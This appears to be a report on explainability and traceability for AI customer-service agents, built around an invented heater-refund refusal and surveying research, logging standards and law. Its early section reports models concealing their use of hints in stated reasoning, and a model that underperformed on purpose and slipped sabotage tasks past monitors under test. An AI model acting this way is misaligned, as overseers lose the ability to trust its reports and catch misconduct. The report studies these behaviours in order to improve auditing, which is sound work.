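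The best-known results came from Anthropic in 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the reasoning models in that work acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using them. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the 20% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

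Later work found that measured faithfulness depends heavily on what researchers test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without a separate reasoning stage, although the study used only one kind of hint. It also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent that behaves this way might report a customer's attempt to mislead it but omit the ordinary note in the file that decided the case.

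The text a customer sees may be less informative than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count from a companion study of 12 open-weight reasoning models and six types of hint. Hints came up in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. A keyword count is a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint to dismiss it, or mention it and still give a different reason for its answer. The 87.5% therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's finding. But the gap between reasoning and answers is a good reason not to rely on the letter to the customer as evidence of what happened.

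Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. According to *Lie to Me*, one group cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the model's answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. These results vary with the model and the task, so a faithfulness rate from logic puzzles can't be assumed to apply to refunds.

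A company also can't count on newer models being easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people and software find it harder to detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors.

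OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A returns agent has no instruction to deceive anyone, so the results don't show that its stated reasons are false. But in other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a model can behave better while its reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what it is doing. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

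### Explaining a run from its trace

If the agent's own account is unreliable, a company needs another source of explanation. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared feature attribution with examining the agent's trace, the step-by-step record of its actions, tool calls and observations. Feature attribution, a common way to explain older machine-learning models, estimates how much each input feature pushed a prediction up or down. Its best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

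The researchers first tested feature attribution on a task that suits it, classifying job postings as IT or non-IT. To test whether the explanations were stable, they altered the data slightly and compared the resulting feature rankings. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple word-based model and 0.61 for a neural network, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The agent experiments ran OpenAI's o4-mini on the 50 customer-service tasks of TAU-bench Airline and GPT-4.1 on the 33 web tasks of AssistantBench. A GPT-5 judge read each trace without access to the run's outcome and flagged violations of six criteria. The flags on the airline tasks were distributed as follows.

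| What the judge flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions that didn't match the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Not noticing or recovering from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choosing an unsuitable tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for this problem and 73.5% of the others. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, so a flaw in the trace did not necessarily cause the failure. AssistantBench adds little evidence because only two of its runs succeeded.

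The samples are small, and the numbers are not fully consistent. The percentages for the airline tasks fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but the paper's count for that benchmark is 22 and 28.

Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to the judge's six yes-or-no marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP, an attribution method, to that model. Matching the goal was the most influential criterion, followed by keeping track of the state. This ranking describes the runs as a group, so it can't locate the mistake in a particular run, as a trace can. They concluded that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose failures in agent runs.

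That is plausible, but the experiment barely tests it. Attribution used only the judge's marks, not the original runs, and no one planted errors at known steps to see which method would find them. The judge was itself a language model, and its flags show correlations rather than causes.

A simpler reason to prefer the trace is that attribution can rank only the facts the agent had. In the heater case, it would probably put the 45 days at the top, while a trace would show anyone who thought to check that the agent never looked for a recall. When a decision takes several steps, a good explanation often depends on a good record, but the record doesn't guarantee an explanation.

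### Which to require first

Few companies can build everything at once, and researchers disagree about which requirement should come first.

The case for traceability starts from the weakness of explanations. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, warns that explanations can become "just-so" stories that lend credibility to a mistaken idea. He thinks policy should make companies disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system, and why they consider it adequate, rather than explain each thing it does. People accept human decisions without knowing the mechanism behind them. He also argues that a right to individual explanations misses effects across a whole population. The heater customer could receive a perfect explanation and never learn that the agent had refused other owners too. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) takes a similar position on agents and raises the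 question of which kinds of trace could make them accountable without full interpretability of the model.

Outsiders can also check a record. An auditor can pick a refusal, ask for the approval and see whether the company can produce it. Azarang's work suggests that many companies would fail this check. He surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. None had a default record containing a fingerprint computed from the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. Many agent platforms offered version numbers, but a label that points to one version can later point to a different one. In one pipeline, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all 14 records, and the pipeline's own checks didn't flag it. An outside tool found the gap by reading the published records. It is hard to imagine an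 equally simple check for a false explanation.

The opposing view is that a decision nobody can justify isn't accountable, however well the company has logged it. According to *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), an audit trail assembled from logs is evidence of how a system behaved but doesn't contain the reasoning, and an institution's legitimacy depends partly on the basis for its decisions. Azarang also separates traceability from what he calls justifiability, meaning that the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit a step. Only a check for justifiability can lead to a refusal. He applies this check to software releases, but it fits a returns desk as well. The retailer could log all 9,400 decisions that its agent makes alone each month without anyone asking whether it should refuse recalled heaters. Cigna could name the doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial,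 but an independent reviewer still found that the denied test was justified.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Kroll mainly objects to accounts of how a system works internally, while his opponents want reasons for its decisions. The head of product safety can judge from the claim, the policy and the recall notice whether a refusal is justified, without knowing how the model works. But Kroll's position also requires some explanation of the model's behaviour. He imagines a lending model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers, and argues that careful validation should reject it because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. To reject it for that reason, someone first has to discover that the model is using clothes.

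A company should build traceability first, because it can't go back and create a record it never kept. With a good record, it may be able to work out a reason afterwards, or at least establish that there wasn't one. It still needs to add explainability once the log is built. Chaduvula et al. and Raza et al. both propose a "minimal explanation packet", which bundles an explanation with the evidence behind it. The retailer could do something similar for refusals by linking each stated reason to the rule and the facts it relies on.

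### What each requirement is for

| Purpose | What it mainly needs | In the heater case | What the other requirement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Traceability | What the agent read and did, and who had given it permission | Possible causes to test |
| Appeal | Explainability | A reason that the customer can dispute | Proof that this was the rule applied, and of who applied it |
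| Audit | Traceability | A sample of refusals that an outsider can check | A check on whether the stated reasons fit the cases |
| Correction of the rule | Both | The reason exposes the gap in the policy, and the records identify other refused owners | |

Traceability should help an investigator find the step where things went wrong. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes this for OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and use tools. If OpenClaw sends the wrong message, the investigator should be able to determine what context it used and which step introduced the problem. The agent's own account can suggest where to look, but the investigator should check it before including it in the findings.

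The customer who appeals needs a short explanation she can respond to, rather than 40 pages of tool calls. It should tell her that the retailer applied the 30-day limit and didn't consider the recall. European data-protection law also gives people a right to certain information about automated decisions. The person who hears the appeal should decide the claim again from the facts instead of defending what the agent wrote. If that person can't find a reason they would be willing to sign, the retailer should reverse the refusal, even if the log is complete.

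## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

The person who hears the heater customer's appeal works from the decision record, the stored evidence needed to reconstruct a decision. Most software keeps logs, but they rarely hold enough evidence for that. According to The Unattested Agent's *A Decision Trace Is Not a Log*, even a good platform log of a tool call holds only the time, the agent's name, the tool, its parameters, the response code and the delay. The retailer could tell from such a log that its agent looked up an order at 14:09, but not which policy the agent was applying or who had allowed it to recommend a refusal.

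Information missing from a decision's record often exists elsewhere. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model version, instruction templates and settings were in use, who approved the release and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, that information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads. Investigators may eventually be able to piece it together, but not if the configuration file has since changed.

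### The record for the heater

In this version of the invented case, the agent recommends refusing the claim, a reviewer agrees, and the head of product safety reverses the refusal five days later. The last column shows which question nobody could answer if that field were missing.

| Field | Entry | Written by | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | R-20418, repeated on every entry | Returns software | Which entries belong to this claim? |
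| Inputs as they stood | Customer's message, which doesn't mention the recall; heater, $340, delivered 1 September; no recall flag | Order system | What could the agent have known on 16 October? |
| Model and instructions | Model release of 3 August, instructions version 31, settings | Software that calls the model | Which other claims did the same set-up handle? |
| Rule | Returns policy, version 12 | Policy store | Which rule was in force that day? |
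| Tool calls and results | Order found, delivery date found, no other calls | Tool gateway | Did the agent look for a recall? |
| Recommendation | "Refuse: 15 days late, no exception applies" | Agent | What did the agent tell the reviewer? |
| Escalation trigger | Amount above $200 | Refund tool | Did a person get the case because it was strange or because it was expensive? |
| Delegated authority | Workflow manager lets the agent recommend; senior refunds reviewer lets the reviewer on duty decide single claims | Permission system | On whose authority did each of them act? |
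| Reviewer's screen | Message, price, dates, 30-day rule, recommendation | Review software | Could the reviewer have known about the recall? |
| Decision | Refused, 16 October, 14:12, reviewer's login | Review software | What did the retailer decide, and under whose login? |
| Reason | "Outside the 30-day window" | Reviewer | What ground can the customer dispute? |
| Later changes | Reversed 21 October by the head of product safety; $340 paid under policy version 13 | Review software, payment system | Does the refusal still stand? |

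Some gaps in the record lead to a wrong answer rather than no answer. If the retailer doesn't save the agent's inputs, an investigator in November will look up the heater in the order system, find it marked as recalled, and conclude that the agent ignored a warning it never received.

The entry for tool calls matters because it can reveal that the agent never made a particular lookup. An investigator has to infer this from the lookup's absence from the list, and can do so only if the gateway records every call.

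Records of approvals need particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its written policy requires a separate server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the attachment. One email goes to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's log holds no matching approval. If that log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. For another email, the agent's entry lacks an identifier and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this case "undecidable" because the approval may have existed. Reporting the second email as a violation would be a mistake, although losing the log is itself a failure.

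The retailer's approvals should likewise name the order and the amount. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), proposes minimum requirements for logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It requires seven kinds of entry, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the action requested and whether the system allowed it (IETF, 2026). As Zhao points out, it doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A refund log could therefore meet the minimum without showing how much the agent refunded. A working group has since adopted the draft, but it is unfinished and isn't binding.

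### Facts and statements

The agent's statement "no exception applies" is only its own account, whereas the gateway logged each tool call as it went through. The retailer should therefore store the agent's statements in separate, labeled fields and never let the agent fill in the others. The reviewer's reason is also a personal account, and the reviewer should write it down when making the decision. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct reasoning later from a system's stored state.

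In most agent products, the same program, called the harness, carries out the model's actions and writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved files showed no sign of them.

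Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Untouched records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

A second account worked much better. Software outside the harness logged the processes the harness started and everything that passed between the harness and the model. The researchers compared the two accounts under rules fixed beforehand and found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to refunds.

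A retailer already has some records it can check the agent's log against. Its payment provider records every refund, so the retailer can look for refunds missing from the log and for logged refunds missing from the provider's records. Payment records don't include refusals, so to find a refusal the agent never logged, the retailer has to go through the list of claims received and check that each one has a recorded outcome.

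### Joining the entries

The twelve fields come from several systems, and the case number links them. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that every participant record its own part and pass on a shared identifier, along with references to earlier events. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault. The web standard W3C Trace Context can carry identifiers between systems, but Kühlewind and Birkholz say it needs extending to cover identity, delegation and changes in authorisation.

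Programmers often follow a request through several systems by dividing the work into "spans", as *Traccia* (2026) explains. A span might be one model call or one tool call, and each can contain smaller ones. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for naming the details of AI spans. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), these cover the model requested, the model that responded, the amount of text processed, and agent and tool operations. Recording both model names helps because a supplier may answer a request for one model with a different version. The conventions are still marked "Development". *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that they have no numbered releases and that one field has already been renamed, so a company should save the date of the version it followed.

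Such traces can omit what authorised an action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that a span for a software call may not identify the policy decision or delegated authority behind it, and that different delegations can produce identical logs. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) compared sample traces in six vendors' formats. He could recover the action from all six, but the policy behind it was missing from three and the authorisation from one. None exposed the model's reasoning. Solozobov used one hand-made example per format and classified them all with his own tool, so the results are more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking of vendors.

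The W3C's PROV standard offers a way to describe how the entries relate. It has three basic classes:

- An entity is a piece of data, such as version 12 of the policy.
- An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as a model call.
- An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or software.

In the heater case, a model call used the order and the policy to generate a recommendation, and the reviewer's decision used that recommendation to generate the refusal. An investigator can trace these links back from the refusal to its inputs. The retailer could also trace them forward from version 12 to every other refusal that relied on it, and so find the other heater owners it turned away.

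*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents. It builds a graph that links each tool run to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, response, model name and settings. The team developed it around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses how to print each layer. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. Researchers can use the graph to trace the mistake to its source. The evaluation was preliminary because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished.

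### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint. If someone later changes "refused" to "approved", the entry no longer matches its fingerprint, and to hide the change they would have to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward. A secret key makes this recalculation harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain with a key against 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs, and the chain exposed all of them.

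Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from the beginning. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that this can be detected only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. It is also easy to cut off the end of a log unnoticed, since the remaining entries still match. The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), for example, accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. The retailer could guard against both kinds of tampering by sending its auditor the latest fingerprint every night. Storing the fingerprint with another department would help less if the same managers also control the log.

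A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that its recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. Zhao proves the general point by comparing two hypothetical months with identical agent logs. In the first month the agent did only what the log shows, while in the second it also refused a customer without logging the refusal. Any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both months, so it can't establish that either log is complete.

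A hash chain also doesn't prevent false entries. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but the outside account revealed every omission and addition.

### Why a rerun is no substitute

Saving only the inputs and running the agent again may not reproduce the original decision. This often works with ordinary software, but language models usually pick their words with some randomness, suppliers replace models, and the tools may now return different data. For example, the order system's new recall flag might lead the agent to approve the heater claim, but that would not show what happened in October.

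Small differences between runs also add up. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each of eight steps, independently of the others, it has only a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of repeating the whole run. The record therefore has to contain what the model wrote and what the tools returned. Reruns are still useful for testing which facts influence the agent and seeing what it tends to do, but they don't show what it did in the original run.

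### What the record costs

Storing text is cheap. If the returns agent makes eight model calls per claim and each takes up 40 kilobytes, 10,000 claims a month produce 3.2 gigabytes. Keeping a second account roughly doubles this. Dai and colleagues needed 1.08 times the size of the original records, or 2.78 times as they actually stored it, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Customers' photographs would take more space, and the time people spend reading the records probably costs more than any of this storage.

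Personal data is harder to handle. *Mandato* (2026) stores fingerprints of sensitive values instead of the values themselves, so anyone who later produces an original can prove that it matches. (Someone could identify a phone number by fingerprinting every possible number, so the software should add a random secret before calculating the fingerprint.) *aiAuthZ* encrypts personal content and makes it unrecoverable after a set period, but the chain can still be verified. After that, the retailer could still prove that it refused a claim, but nobody could use the erased inputs to reconstruct why.

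Full records also contain trade secrets, such as the agent's instructions and the score at which the retailer suspects fraud. Publishing that score would help fraudsters stay below it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose individual events, so an auditor could see the entries for one claim without seeing the rest.

Recording what reviewers saw, and for how long, is a form of workplace monitoring. Timings can help expose a cursory review, as in the Cigna case, but managers can also use them to rush reviewers. The retailer could tell reviewers exactly what it records, look at an individual's timings only for a disputed case or an audit, and bar managers from using them to set targets.

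Fields in a record can have different retention periods, subject to any legal minimum. A photograph may be unnecessary once the time for an appeal has passed, but the decision and the rule version should be kept for as long as someone might question the outcome. Short periods are risky because many problems surface late. OpenAI found the break-in at the Medicare portal only by going back through old runs weeks later, and might never have found it if it had deleted its records after 30 days.

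### A reconstruction drill

The best test of a record is to have someone outside the returns team rebuild past decisions from it. The retailer should choose the cases at random from the list of claims received, because a sample from the decision log would leave out any case missing from the log. The outsider gets the records and the questions from the heater table, but may not ask the team for help or rerun the agent.

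For each answer, the outsider cites the supporting entry and its author. Solozobov's four categories would work for scoring the answers: the evidence is complete, partial, missing, or exists but can't be inspected. The retailer should also time the work, because if rebuilding one refusal takes a day, the record won't be much use when 900 heater owners complain.

Zhao suggests a further test, which nobody had yet tried. The organiser deletes fields from some of the records and checks whether the reader recognises which questions can no longer be answered. If the organiser of the retailer's drill removes the field showing what the reviewer saw, a reader who still explains it confidently is guessing, and the team may be making the same guesses in real appeals.

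Ten cases are enough to find gaps that affect most records, but not rarer ones. If one record in ten lacks the reviewer's screen, a random sample of ten will miss the problem 35% of the time. With 30 cases, the chance falls to 4%. If the outsider has to phone the workflow manager to find out which policy was in force, the record has failed on that question, even when the manager remembers the answer.

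## What law and official guidance require of deciders and records

A retailer may have no legal duty to run a reconstruction drill. Laws on automated decisions mostly cover particular kinds of decision, such as credit or hiring, whether or not the company uses an agent. They determine when a person must be involved, what the company must explain, which records it must keep, and sometimes who pays for a mistake.

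### When a person has to decide

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

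A company might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by letting software decide and having an employee sign. The EU Court of Justice limited this option in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe her an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have made a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

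The same reasoning could apply to agents that pass assessments to each other. If a supplier's fraud-checking agent labels a customer "likely fraud" and the retailer nearly always refuses people with that label, the supplier may have made the decision. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the effect on the customer must still be significant.

Non-binding guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities add that a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. The United Kingdom put a similar idea into binding law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would probably not count as meaningfully involved.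 The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, reach a human and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain under tighter limits.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU version too, by letting a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, so Article 22 continued to apply as written.

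The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires people to supervise a system, but not to decide each case themselves. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review (2026), the main list of these, Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider that develops such a system must design it so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer therefore couldn't assign oversight to someone who may only approve what the system proposes.

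These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still in draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) appeared, so some companies can't yet be sure whether their systems qualify.

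California's law of September 2026 against AI-only firing decisions is narrower. It concerns dismissals, so it gives a refused customer nothing.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision covered by Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

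A company could find this out by rerunning its agent with one fact changed, within the limits described earlier. The words "actually applied" also rule out a reason that played no part in the outcome.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company can't decide for itself to withhold an explanation on those grounds. It doesn't have to publish its secrets, but it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

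The AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. People can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on output from most Annex III systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text that Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a company couldn't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

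It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It lies outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the articles that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A rejected job applicant could argue that lawmakers would have listed Article 86 among the postponed articles if they had wanted to delay it. The employer could point to the amended Article 111(2). Under that article, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. That seems to exempt today's systems from Article 86 as well, until a court decides otherwise.

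The requirement to give reasons is much older in American credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You didn't reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough. The official commentary also requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so a lender can't let a language model compose a plausible explanation afterwards.

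The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that complex algorithms don't excuse lenders from this duty. In May 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents. Whatever standing the circulars have now, the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which a withdrawal of guidance can't repeal. In the United States, a customer would be entitled to specific reasons if the invented retailer's agent refused her a $340 store card, but that law gives her no such right when the agent refuses to refund $340 for her heater.

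### Logs and the delayed dates

The AI Act divides its logging duties between the company that builds a high-risk system and the one that uses it. The table shows when each article discussed here applies. Annex I systems are those covered by EU product-safety laws, such as AI in medical devices.

| Article | Who owes what | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds in automatic recording of events | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
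| 14 | The provider designs the system for effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls, for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent overseers and keeps the logs it controls, for at least six months | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | The deployer explains its decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper | Not covered |

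Systems already in use may be exempt from these duties for longer. According to the European Union's amending regulation, if a company lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model can also be exempt while the design stays unchanged. An employer could buy a recruitment system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 because the supplier sold the first unit in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

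This exemption fits a packaged product better than an agent, whose supplier may replace the language model, rewrite the instructions and add a tool within a few months. It isn't obvious which of these is a "significant change" in design, and a company that wants to rely on the exemption would need a record of every change to prove that none was significant.

A company could comply fully with Article 12 and still might be unable to reconstruct a decision. The article covers recording events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. It doesn't expressly require a record of the policy version, what the reviewer saw on screen or who had delegated authority to whom. An investigator of the heater refusal would need all three.

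Six months is also short. The retailer in the example refused the claim on 16 October, so under a six-month rule it could delete the log in mid-April, before the customer next needed a heater. But six months is the minimum, and both articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose. For consumer credit in the United States, Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep the application, the information it used and any written reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

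### Who pays when the chatbot is wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept requests after travel.

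Moffatt booked both flights at full price and applied for the reduction six days after the death, but the airline refused. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline says it offered a $200 coupon. Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

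In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

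Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but he used C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

The case is famous but carries little legal weight. The legal academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to a mailing list as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it an incremental step from earlier rulings about pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions seem fair. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no occasion to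 consider how much testing reasonable care would have required.

The chatbot in Moffatt also only gave information, while a returns agent can promise or pay money. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company must honour a promise that exceeds its agent's authority limit. Its reasoning would help a customer who waited until day 45 because the agent told her she had 60 days. It would help the heater's owner much less, because the agent described the 30-day policy accurately and she didn't buy the heater on its advice.

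### Singapore's framework for agents

The rules above came from lawmakers and judges who mostly had other kinds of system in mind. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written specifically about agents. It published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. The government's launch announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance that recommends measures.

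The framework suggests requiring human approval at four kinds of point:

- high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or actions that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

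If the invented retailer took the examples literally, a person would have to approve every refund and every email. IMDA evidently doesn't intend that, since it also gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and it acknowledges that continuous oversight is impractical at scale. The list is better used as a set of candidates from which a company chooses the actions that need approval.

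One of the framework's case studies shows how a company might sort them. Dayos, an automation firm, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Asking whether review is realistic is a useful addition to a table of authority limits, but the account doesn't include error rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

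The most relevant recommendation for unplanned cases is to deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action without an approval policy. This is sensible for payments and deletions, but it would miss the heater claim, because refusing a late return is a familiar action with an established policy and only the circumstances are new.

IMDA also covers shared responsibility. The organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does, even if other companies supplied the model, the platform and the tools. Inside the organisation, the framework divides the work among four groups:

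- leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process;
- product teams build, test and monitor the agent;
- security teams protect it;
- users follow the policies and report problems.

This divides work by department, so a company that adopts it still has to name who decides a particular case and who may change the rule.
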